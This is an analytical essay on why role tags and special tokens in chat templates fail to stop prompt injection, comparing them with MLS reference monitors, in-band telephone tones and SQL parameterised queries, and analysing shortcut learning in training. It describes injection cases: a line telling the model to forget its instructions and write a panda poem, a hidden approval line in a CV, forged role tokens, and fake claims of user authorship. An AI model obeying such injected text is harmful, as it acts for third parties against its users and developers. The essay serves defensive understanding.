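# Why security labels on text fail to protect language models

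## How roles and labels reach a language model

Role tags are markers in a large language model's input that indicate the source of the text that follows. The source may be the company that runs the model, the developer of an application that uses it, the user, outside material such as a web page, or the model itself. Chat assistants depend on these tags, as do agents, which are assistants that can also take actions such as sending email or running code. Developers use role tags partly for security. They want an assistant to carry out requests from its user, but not requests that merely appear on a web page the user asked about.

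A role tag is an in-band label, meaning it is in the same input as the text it describes, and the same model reads both. How much protection such a label can give depends a good deal on its physical form, which chat applications don't show on screen.

### One conversation, seen twice

Suppose someone asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco. The chat window shows the question in one bubble and the reply, "sunny, 20 degrees", in another, perhaps with a small notice between them that the assistant consulted a weather service. Each speaker has a separate place on the screen, so a human reader can easily tell them apart.

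A language model receives a conversation as one unbroken string, without the chat bubbles that a person sees. OpenAI (2025) uses an exchange about the weather in San Francisco to explain harmony, the input format of its gpt-oss models. The string opens with a system message that gives the model's identity and the current date. A developer message then asks for a friendly tone and lists the weather functions that the model may call. The user's turn consists of a marker, the word "user", a second marker, the question and a closing marker. The next part is labeled "assistant" and contains the model's note to itself that it needs the weather function, followed by its call to that function. The result (sunny, temperature 20) comes next, under the function's name. The string ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant", and the text that the model generates from there is the reply that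 the person sees.

The model processes this string as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the string and runs the model again. Repeating this step, called next-token prediction, produces a reply of any length. When the model generates the token that signals a function call, the software pauses the loop, runs the function, adds the result to the string and resumes.

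Apart from its weights, the numbers fixed by training, the model has only the string to work from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that if somebody deletes a turn from the string, the model has no record of that exchange, and if somebody rewrites one of the model's earlier replies, the model has only the new version. A person can tell their own thoughts from another person's speech because the two arrive by different routes, but a model's earlier reasoning, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach it by the same route.

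A chat template is the fixed format in which software joins messages and their role tags into one token sequence. Templates differ between models, and a model works properly only with the one it was trained on. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without its template, harmony. Templates mark the boundaries between parts with special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries that outside text cannot produce if it is properly sanitised. In harmony, token 200006 opens a message, token 200008 separates the header from the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The role name in the header is an ordinary word that anyone can type, and it counts as part of a role tag only because of the reserved tokens around it.

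A role tag is a few more tokens in the model's input. The model processes them the same way it processes the words of the question, and training determines how much they affect its prediction.

### The intended order of privilege

Developers intend text from different roles to carry different amounts of authority, or privilege. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, is the fullest public statement of such an order. The October 2025 version ranks fixed "root" rules highest, followed by system messages (which only OpenAI can supply), developer messages, user messages, and finally default guidelines that context can override. Tool messages, which contain program output and fetched web pages, have no authority, and neither does quoted text inside any other message. OpenAI updated the Spec again on August 18, 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model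 Release Notes* (2026) lists none to these levels.

The names of the roles have changed, which can confuse readers of older papers. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses "system message" for the application developer's text and ranks it first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) later renamed the developer's role "developer" and put a "platform" role for OpenAI itself above it. The company now calls that top role "system". The order has stayed much the same, with system first, then developer, user and tool.

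The instruction hierarchy is the rule that when instructions conflict, the one with higher privilege prevails. If a developer sets up a mathematics tutor to give only hints and a student demands the full solution, the tutor should keep giving hints. When the instructions don't conflict, the model should follow the lower-privilege one too. For example, a car-sales assistant should reply in Spanish if a user asks it to.

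Two provisions in the Spec complicate the ranking of roles. OpenAI defines the user role as what end users type, but also as a "catch-all" for any other data given to the model, so a user tag can enclose text that no user wrote. Authority can also pass down to lower-ranked text. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature implicitly gives some authority to the project's instruction files, although those files reach the model as tool output.

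Under the Spec, assistant messages have no authority, and the model should not let its own earlier messages affect how it interprets higher-level rules. This seems sensible because developers can send OpenAI's models "assistant" messages that no model generated. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is useless unless the model relies on it. Harmony gives this reasoning a separate channel. OpenAI tells developers to feed the reasoning back to the model while it is calling tools, and generally to drop it once the final answer is complete.

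Ye and colleagues argue that a model gives reasoning text a kind of blanket trust, since it would gain nothing from reasoning if it had to derive every conclusion again. They think this text is more privileged in practice than the user's. This does not strictly contradict the Spec, because the Spec ranks instructions, and reasoning steers an answer without being an instruction from anyone. But it means the Spec's official order gives no real rank to a very influential part of the string.

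### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from a low-privilege source that gets a model to treat it as a higher-privilege instruction. Willison's *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* discusses a harmless example from a course on writing prompts. Someone asks a model to summarise a passage containing a line that tells the reader to forget the previous instructions and write a poem about cuddly panda bears. A good summary might mention the line, but if the model writes the poem, the injection has worked. The course recommended putting delimiters (here a row of punctuation marks) around the passage to prevent this, and Willison called its treatment of prompt injection "very misleading". Such delimiters are also in-band labels, made up by whoever writes the prompt.

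The same thing can happen when the line about pandas is on a web page that the assistant has fetched. Wallace and colleagues call it a direct injection when the user of an application supplies the text, and an indirect injection when the text comes from a third party through browsing or another tool. Indirect injection is more worrying for users because they may never see the injected text. A poem does no damage, but an email assistant that mistook an incoming email for a command could forward the user's private mail to a stranger.

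Jailbreaks, a related problem, are attempts to bypass the safety behaviour a model learned in training, and they often conflict with no earlier instruction in the conversation. An injection exploits the model's confusion about whose instructions to follow, and it can succeed even when the request would be acceptable from someone authorised to make it.

### From typed names to security duties

Roles began as a way to get useful answers from language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued whatever text it received. Ye and colleagues recall that a user who sent it a simple arithmetic problem might get another problem back. People found that it helped to type "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The training data contained many dialogues in that form, in which an answer usually comes next.

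Thomas (2025) describes a fuller version, the "transcript hack". The user began with a paragraph that introduced the rest of the text as a transcript of a conversation between a person and a very intelligent bot that always answered usefully. This gave the model, which predicts the next token, a sensible text to continue. The hack worked well with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 but failed with the company's earlier models.

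*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) extended the idea with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. None showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the model's scores on avoiding harm also improved. At this stage, the word "Assistant" worked by evoking a character whose behaviour the model could extrapolate, and it did not give anyone's instructions priority.

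With ChatGPT, in 2022, the typed names became tags that software inserted and users could no longer edit. Developers got access to this arrangement in March 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* explained that developers would now send a sequence of messages with metadata instead of unstructured text. It added that the model still consumed a sequence of tokens, in a new format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML). According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI had trained the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on special tokens that marked off the parts of the prompt.

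Developers later added more roles. OpenAI and others introduced a tool role to return the results of simple function calls, and it became the channel through which agents receive everything from the outside world. Developers also separated the reasoning role from the assistant role because the two kinds of text have different training needs. Answers should be short and clean, but rewarding concision in reasoning would penalise the exploration and backtracking it requires.

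The tags now have to indicate who outranks whom, which text may be hostile, what persona the model has been using and what style of writing should come next. Ye and colleagues stress that nobody planned this accumulation of uses, which seems right, but people have hoped for a security benefit since software first inserted the tags. OpenAI wrote in its original ChatML document that marking the source of each piece of text offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". The GitHub user edwardzjl (2023) preserved a copy of the document in *openai's chat markup language*.

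A year later, the hope was still unfulfilled. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that models often gave a developer's system message the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. They proposed training models to respect an order of privilege.

### Forging a label and heeding it

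Discussions of role tags often conflate two questions, whether an outsider can forge the label and whether the model acts on it. The ChatML document contains evidence on both.

OpenAI warned in the document against building the input as one raw piece of text, because users could then forge special tokens. If software pastes a user's words into a raw string and only then converts the string to tokens, a user who types the characters of a special token gets a real one and can open a message under any role. The company compared this to SQL injection, in which text entered into a web form runs as a database command. As with SQL injection, the remedy is to keep outside text separate from the control markers, or to sanitise it so that an imitation marker has no effect. Ye and colleagues give the example of a user who types a reasoning tag into Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The model may receive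 ordinary tokens that spell out the tag instead of the reserved token.

Correct sanitising prevents a stranger who can only supply the text of a web page or an email from forging labels. It does not restrict people who legitimately control the string, such as someone running an open-weight model on their own computer or a developer who fills in assistant messages by hand.

Even when no attacker is involved, a genuine system tag may have little effect if the model has had little training on it. Near the end of the same ChatML document, OpenAI advised developers to try moving their instructions into a user message if the system message did not work. It explained that it had so far trained its models on only a few system messages, so the models paid "much more attention" to user examples.

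The panda poem shows the same gap with an attacker present. When the request sits on a web page, the software correctly wraps the page in a tool tag, and the attacker has forged nothing. A sanitiser has nothing to remove, since the request is a plain English sentence. If the model writes the poem anyway, the label was authentic but did not control what the model did. An attacker can also add a claim, in ordinary language, that the sentence comes from the user. That claim is not a special token either, and Ye and colleagues found that such claims make models more likely to obey.

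Nothing in the string enforces the order of privilege, so a model has to learn to follow it in training. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec partly a target and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations that training did not cover. With role tags, the model could be relying on any cue that usually accompanied the right tag in the training data, such as the way users tend to phrase their requests, instead of the tag itself.

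## Labels with an enforcer and labels without one

Operating systems also use security labels, and some are very hard to defeat. *Label*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a security label as information that represents the security level of an object, such as a file. Such a label is as passive as a role tag, and it protects the file only because a separate program checks it before anyone can read the contents.

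### A file label and a refused read

*Changing file sensitivity in MLS*, a manual page for Red Hat's version of Linux, gives an example of multi-level security (MLS), a policy that by default sorts files and users into sixteen levels, from s0 (least sensitive) to s15. User1 has clearance s1 and owns a file labelled s1. After an administrator raises the file's label to s2, User1 tries to display the file and gets the error "Permission denied".

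The contents of the file are the same as before, and User1 still owns it. The ordinary file permissions in the example would let the owner read it, so the label alone accounts for the refusal. A program has to ask the operating system for the contents to display the file. Before releasing any of them, the operating system compares the file's level with the user's and applies a fixed rule. According to Red Hat's *Using Multi-Level Security (MLS)*, users can read files at their own level and below. A sentence inside the file saying that everyone may read it would make no difference, because the comparison does not involve the text. Even someone who logs in as root, the account with administrative rights over the machine, cannot read top-secret files under this policy.

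The component that makes the comparison is a reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the concept for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Anderson and a panel of specialists assumed that some users would be malicious and able to run programs of their own. They wanted the system to check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. They set three requirements for the checking mechanism:

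- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they cannot know that it works correctly in every case.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the work that the operating system did for a program. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered too many to verify, and several attempts to break into it had succeeded.

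Anderson did not think such break-in exercises could ever show that a system was secure. They can reveal a real flaw if the team gets in, but if the team fails, the system's security is still unknown.

### Telephone tones that callers could imitate

A reference monitor also depends on certainty about who is making each request. The American long-distance telephone network of the 1950s and 1960s lacked that certainty about its control signals because it used in-band signalling, in which control signals share a channel with the content. Weaver, a Bell engineer, explained in 1951 that the signalling system used a distinctive frequency within the voice band, which passed along the line as readily as speech.

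The exchanges at the two ends of a long-distance line marked it as idle by playing a 2,600 Hz tone. If a caller played that tone into the handset, the far exchange treated the call as over, although the caller was still on the line. The caller could then imitate the tones that exchanges used to pass on telephone numbers, and place another call for free. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that a toy whistle from a box of breakfast cereal produced the 2,600 Hz tone.

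Telephone engineers had already dealt with accidental imitations. The patent *Elimination of talk-off in in-band signaling systems* describes the "guard circuit" that most of these systems used. The circuit compared the energy at the signalling frequency with the energy in the rest of the voice band and accepted a tone only if the signalling frequency was stronger for a set length of time. Speech usually has more energy in the rest of the band, so ordinary conversation rarely set off the equipment, but a steady whistle at the right pitch could pass the test. The circuit measured a sound's properties, which were a good guide to its source only while callers were not trying to imitate an exchange.

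Schneier argues that AT&T could not fix the general problem by changing the tones, making them more complicated or trying to keep them secret, because callers still had access to the channel that carried the commands. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, solved it by moving the commands to a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer affected the exchange.

### A query that the database parses first

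Programs that use databases have a similar weakness, but programmers have a reliable remedy for it. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency response team, gives the example of a program that looks up a restaurant's address with this command:

`select street from restaurants where name = 'Zur Post'`

The command is in SQL, a language for querying databases, and the quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. Suppose the program builds the command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If a visitor types "Fred's Pizza", the apostrophe ends the name after "Fred", and the database returns an error when it tries to interpret the rest as SQL. In an attack called SQL injection, an attacker types a command of their own after the quotation mark, and the database may run it.

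The program could mark each quotation mark in the visitor's text as an ordinary character, which programmers call escaping. CERT.at prefers to keep the visitor's text out of the command altogether, by means of a prepared statement, also called a parameterised query. It works as follows:

1. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the name would go: `select street from restaurants where name = ?`
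2. The database parses the command without the visitor's text. This fixes what the command will do, which is to compare each restaurant's name with one value and return the streets of those that match.
3. The program supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the placeholder.
4. The database makes the comparison. It never parses the value as SQL, so the apostrophe in "Fred's Pizza" is one more character to match.

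If a visitor types an entire SQL command, the database looks for a restaurant of that name and presumably finds none. The visitor can change which street the database returns by typing a different name, but cannot change the operation it performs. The placeholder protects only against text that goes into it, so the command is still vulnerable if the programmer also pastes visitors' text directly into it.

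### What a language model lacks

A developer can write a prompt that looks much like a parameterised query, with a fixed instruction to summarise and a marked space for the passage. But no parser turns "summarise" into a fixed procedure before the passage arrives. The model processes the instruction, the markers and the passage together, and its output depends on all of them.

Willison showed in 2023 that an attack can get past delimiters without containing any. The delimiters seemed to work on the prompting course's own example, where the model reported that the instructor had changed the instructions. Willison then considered the obvious attack, in which someone types the delimiters into the passage to end it early. Developers can prevent this by stripping delimiters from the passage or choosing random ones each time. Willison's successful attack used a passage that made the summary appear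 already complete and then asked for a poem about a panda, which the model wrote.

The attack succeeded with the delimiters intact, so protecting them is not enough. However, one success against a 2023 model doesn't show how often such attacks work today.

Willison attributed the problem to the input becoming a list of integers, which erases any difference between instructions and other text. This explanation seems incomplete, because SQL commands and restaurant names are also numbers inside a computer. CERT.at points out that memory stores bits regardless of how the processor will interpret them. Even so, an operating system can tag a region of memory as non-executable, and the processor will then not run anything stored there. That tag is also a number, but the processor has a fixed response to it that the region's contents cannot alter, whereas a language model has no fixed response to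 a role tag.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous, because it encourages them to expect a similarly complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. The model may treat the line as an instruction. David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt, since they only predict the next token. On this view, training models to prioritise instructions, or highlighting which text is data, adds the distinction to a technology that inherently lacks it.

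David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection. He advises developers to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model.

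The argument from next-token prediction shows that the distinction is not built in, but not that a model could never learn to make it reliably. David C's wording is cautious on this point. People also process labels and contents together. CERT.at describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this", meaning that the secretary should check whether it was genuine. The secretary followed the instructions in the email instead. Companies still find secretaries useful despite such mistakes, and a label that usually works can be useful too.

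Neither a secretary nor a model can provide the assurance Anderson wanted. The role tags are in the model's input at every step, but having them there is not the same as checking them. The computation that would have to reject suspect text also takes that text as input, so an attacker who can write the text has some influence over the decision. The model's size is another obstacle. Anderson thought a few hundred thousand instructions were too many to verify, and the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has about 20 billion weights. A weight is not an instruction, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but nobody can examine that many weights and establish how the model will treat a tag in every case.

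### Are special tokens the equivalent of a parameterised query?

Willison's delimiters were ordinary punctuation, which anyone can type. Special tokens are better protected, and some people think they could prevent prompt injection as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. One commenter on Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) called role tags in-band signalling and asked whether people didn't already know to avoid it. Another proposed marking internal text with a character not valid in normal text and stripping that character from all outside input. The commenter wrote that this would require retraining the model but "would fix the problem".

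The argument that labels can protect a language model is reasonable. A program often sends a parameterised query and its value to the database over the same network connection, so sharing a channel cannot be a fatal flaw in itself. The database's software reliably separates the two, and properly sanitised special tokens can mark the boundary between instructions and data just as precisely. Wallace and colleagues cite this precedent for their instruction hierarchy, writing that computing solved SQL injection by not treating user inputs as privileged instructions.

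| | Parameterised query | Chat template with special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted part | SQL command with a placeholder | System or developer message |
| Outside text | The value for the placeholder | The contents of a user or tool message |
| Can outside text end its own section early? | No | No, if the software sanitises it properly |
| What responds to the boundary? | Database code with fixed rules | The trained model that also processes the text |
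| What can outside text change? | Which rows match | Potentially any part of the output |

The analogy holds for the boundary itself, which outside text cannot move in either system. A short conventional program could read the token sequence and determine each token's role with certainty.

In a database, the code that recognises the boundary around a value also restricts what the value can do. But in a chat system, the software that inserts the special tokens finishes before the model runs, and no other component uses the boundaries to restrict how the text affects the output. CERT.at looked through the remedies for older kinds of injection and had seen no equivalent of a prepared statement for language models.

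A database can match "Fred's Pizza" without understanding it, but a model has to interpret a passage to summarise it. User messages are also supposed to contain instructions. In Schneier's view, the same responsiveness to input that makes language models powerful also makes prompt injection possible. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid injections by never following instructions in lower-privilege text, but say this would greatly damage its ability to follow instructions.

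Anderson's panel faced a version of this trade-off in 1972. It thought existing machines could support a secure query system if its builders were trustworthy and its users could only send queries. It did not think those machines could be secure if users could write programs. An assistant that accepts any request in plain English is much closer to a system that lets users write programs than to one that accepts a fixed set of queries.

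Besides preventing forgery, special tokens give developers a reliable marker for training the model because, unlike punctuation, they never appear in an attacker's text if the software sanitises it properly.

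## Why training gives a label authority, and how much

A language model learns to defer to role tags through training, not from a built-in rule. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss, and a tag comes to affect the output only if using it reduces the loss. The tag then works as evidence about the source of the text. Its influence depends on how useful it was in training, so a model may largely ignore even a tag that nobody can forge.

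### What prediction rewards

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Knowing who is speaking helps the model predict, since an angry customer and a support agent tend to continue a sentence differently. But the model can usually infer the speaker from the text's vocabulary, tone and subject. Some pretraining text also has labels, such as the names in a play script, and the model learns to use them where they help. The reserved tokens of a chat template are rare or absent in this text.

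For an ideal predictor, adding a label lowers the average loss by exactly the conditional mutual information between the label and the next token, given the text so far. A label therefore helps only to the extent that it adds information about the next token that the earlier text doesn't provide. It helps most at the start of a document, and hardly at all once the style has made the speaker obvious.

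Developers then fine-tune the model on conversations that contain role tags, training it to imitate example answers or rewarding it for good ones. If the user turns in these conversations contain requests and the tool results contain only weather data and encyclopedia articles, the model can do very well without using the tags, by carrying out anything phrased as a request and treating everything else as information. A tag affects the loss or reward only when the same words call for different responses in different roles, for example when a web page contains a request that the model should not carry out.

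### Labels that gained influence

Labels can become influential when they carry information that a model cannot easily get elsewhere. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the model could use the label but did not have to predict it. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

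They then tested whether a web address in the prompt could steer the finished model. When they added a suitable address for each of ten tasks, the average score of a label-trained model with 1.6 billion weights rose from 56.7 to 57.2. A standard model of the same size, pretrained without labels, rose from 55.7 to 55.8. These differences are small, and the team trained each model only once. The choice of address mattered more on some tasks. On a test of common-sense questions, the label-trained model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content.

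Some of the addresses were invented. No training document came from factquizmaster.com, but the name resembles those of sites with accurate answers, and the model responded as if it were one of them. Evidently a label can steer a model without being true. It doesn't need a meaningful name either. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string during pretraining, the average score was still 56.7. This is encouraging for special tokens, which also start as arbitrary symbols and have to get their meaning from the text they accompany.

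Models that rely on labels can perform worse without them. A model that saw labels throughout pretraining averaged only 50.3 when tested without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes a related trade-off in models trained on artificial grammars. Training with labels made the models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, although they caught up when the prompt was longer. The models seem to have learned to get from the label what they would otherwise have had to work out from the text.

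Some developers now use such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes starting each pretraining example with a readable string that gives its content type, language, domain and source. These labels describe documents but don't give anyone the right to issue instructions.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that bears more directly on authority. The researchers made up aliases for famous people and fine-tuned a model on two kinds of text. "Definitions" linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, while questions and answers gave facts about the person behind an alias. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with one tag always fitted the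 answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the other never did.

The team then fine-tuned the model on new definitions, with new aliases and no questions. In this second round, only the tags showed which definitions were reliable. When tested on questions about the new aliases, the model used the definitions with the reliable tag more. The effect was small but statistically significant. Since the tags were random strings, the effect must have come from the first round of training.

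In a further experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how well the tags predicted reliability. When a tag was right only half the time, it had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they fitted the answers. When it was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more than true definitions with the distrusted one. So a label can override contrary evidence if it has usually been right. But this result concerns only what a model absorbs into its weights during training. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt instead, they saw no such effect.

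In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to accept any statement inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. They used other models to generate thousands of false statements and, for each one, documents such as articles and textbook passages in which it was true. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, to predict each document after seeing the matching statement in the tag. Using the tag lowered the loss because the statement revealed what the document would assert.

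They tested the model on false statements that it had not seen in training, counting an answer only if the model acted on the statement without mentioning the prompt as its source. The rate of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 statements and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Adding more statements seems to matter more than adding more documents about each one. In a smaller experiment with 40 statements, going from 100 documents per statement to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

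Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" hardly appeared when a false statement was inside the tag, but appeared more when the same statement was elsewhere in the system prompt. So the tag changed how the model processed a statement, as well as what it wrote.

The trust the model acquired had limits. When a user twice told it that it was wrong, it gave up the tagged statement more often than models trained on that particular falsehood did. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap of this kind between ordinary prompts and training. In a debate, Llama 3.3 70B often abandoned false claims from its prompt but mostly kept those it had learned from synthetic documents, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. Training with a tag apparently leads a model to treat tagged text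 in a prompt somewhat like learned knowledge. But believing a statement is different from obeying an instruction, and the test statements came from the same generator as the training ones, so the 0.86 is little evidence of how the tag would fare against an attacker.

### When the tag and the style always agree

The labels in these experiments were useful because they added information. Role tags in ordinary conversations often add very little, because the style of the text already shows whether it came from a user or a web page. The training data then cannot determine whether the model will rely on the tag or the style.

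Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network learned to tell them apart and did equally well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their locations. They call such a rule a shortcut. It works on data like the training data but fails under other conditions where the intended rule would still work.

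The network could get every answer right by using either location or shape, so training had no mistake to correct. Only the researchers knew that they meant shape, and more test pictures of the same kind could not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a model can respond correctly to thousands of ordinary conversations while relying only on the style of the text and ignoring the role tags.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on data like the training data. They compare this to a set of equations that has many solutions because it has more unknowns than equations. They distinguish it from cases where a model needs an unwanted cue to get the best score. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions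 relied on ink marks that doctors had made around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information missing from the photograph.

Role tags are generally an underspecified case. A model could rely on the tag without losing accuracy on ordinary conversations, but nothing in the data favors that model over one that relies on other cues. Which one developers get then depends on details of the training process. D'Amour and colleagues found that even changing the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, could produce models with different shortcuts.

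### An example with two cues

A small calculation shows how training might settle the matter. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any language model. Suppose a model has to judge whether a piece of text is an instruction to follow, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. It has two cues. The tag is +1 or −1, and the style is +3 or −3, because style is assumed to be the stronger signal. The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results:

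score = (tag weight × tag) + (style weight × style)

In the training data, the tag and the style are both always right. Any pair of weights fits that data perfectly if the tag weight plus three times the style weight equals 1. A model could therefore use only the tag (weights of 1 and 0) or only the style (weights of 0 and 1/3).

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent then repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, which is the squared difference between the score and the right answer. The style values are three times as large as the tag values, so the style weight grows three times as fast. Training stops when the tag weight is 0.1 and the style weight is 0.3, because the score is then exactly right (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1).

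If the user makes a genuine request in a style that the model associates with web pages, the tag is +1 and the style is −3. The score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model ignores the request. A web page written like a user's request scores +0.8, so the model obeys it. The tag affects the score, but the style determines its sign whenever the two conflict. If both cues had been the same size, each would have received a weight of 0.5, and conflicts would have produced a score of 0.

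The obvious remedy is to include conflicts in the training data. Suppose the cues disagree in 1% of examples and the tag is always right. There is now only one perfect solution, a weight of 1 for the tag and 0 for style. But gradient descent is slow to reach it. How slow depends on the averages of the products of the cues:

- tag × tag: 1
- style × style: 9
- tag × style: 3 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 2.94

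The two-by-two matrix of these numbers has eigenvalues of about 9.96 and 0.036. Each eigenvalue gives the speed at which the model learns one combination of the weights. The fast combination raises both weights together, which is enough to fit the agreeing examples. The slow one raises the tag weight and lowers the style weight, and the model learns it about 280 times more slowly.

| Stage of training | Tag weight | Style weight | Score when both cues are positive | Score when only the tag is positive |
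|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues always agree, fully trained | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 1% conflicts, only the fast combination learned | 0.097 | 0.296 | 0.99 | −0.79 |
| 1% conflicts, fully trained | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the model still gets every conflict wrong, even though the squared error has fallen by almost 97% and the model classifies 99% of the training examples correctly. A developer who looked only at these averages could easily think training was finished. If each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient of half the squared error, the model gets almost all the way to this stage in one step, but it only begins to follow the tag in conflicts after about 160 steps.

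More conflicts would help. If they made up 10% of the data, the slow combination would be about 29 times slower than the fast one, instead of 280.

### What the example leaves out

The slow direction also appears outside the two-cue case. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a standard approximation for very wide neural networks in which the error along each direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue for that direction and t the training time. They show that shortcuts have larger eigenvalues, and so are learned faster, when most training examples share them. In one dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of each kind appear in front of the matching background, water or land, and the directions a network learned fastest responded mainly to the background.

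The example is too pessimistic in some respects. Language models start fine-tuning with a lot of knowledge, whereas the two weights started at zero. Developers can also repeat the rare conflicts or give them extra weight. Many use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the changes to each weight. If the cues always agreed, Adam would bring both weights to 0.25. The score would then be −0.5 when only the tag is positive, so style would still outweigh the tag, but by less than in the example.

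In another respect the example is too optimistic, because a linear model does eventually reach the right weights. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which the paper calls availability. Its datasets had an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a less accurate but more available shortcut. Linear models relied on the shortcut about as much as its accuracy justified. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units made networks rely on it too much, and deeper networks relied on it even more. In one test, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as large, and the network favoured it over the more accurate feature.

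Language models are deep and nonlinear, and style is probably far more available to them than a tag, because style runs through every sentence while a tag takes up a few tokens at the start of a message. A model may therefore keep relying on style even after training on examples where the tag is more accurate, though this is an inference from much simpler networks.

Pretraining can also change which features a model prefers. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an earlier kind of language model, to classify sentences. The fine-tuning data fitted two rules equally well. One was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contained "the". They then tested the models on sentences where the rules disagreed.

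Most of the models could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one available, even after pretraining on relatively little text. But when the superficial rule also fitted, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used that instead. The standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, used the grammatical rule fairly often. A model may therefore be able to detect a feature long before it relies on it, and the same could be true of role tags.

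Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the fine-tuning data with examples in which only the grammatical rule was right. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to mostly following that rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never completed the switch. So a few examples in which the rules conflict can be enough to teach a model the right one, which is much better than the two-cue example suggests.

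Training a model to rely on role tags may not work as quickly. Grammar helps predict almost any sentence, so pretraining had already pushed RoBERTa towards the rule the researchers wanted. With role tags, pretraining probably pushes models towards judging the speaker by style instead, because style helps identify speakers throughout the pretraining data and the tags rarely appear there.

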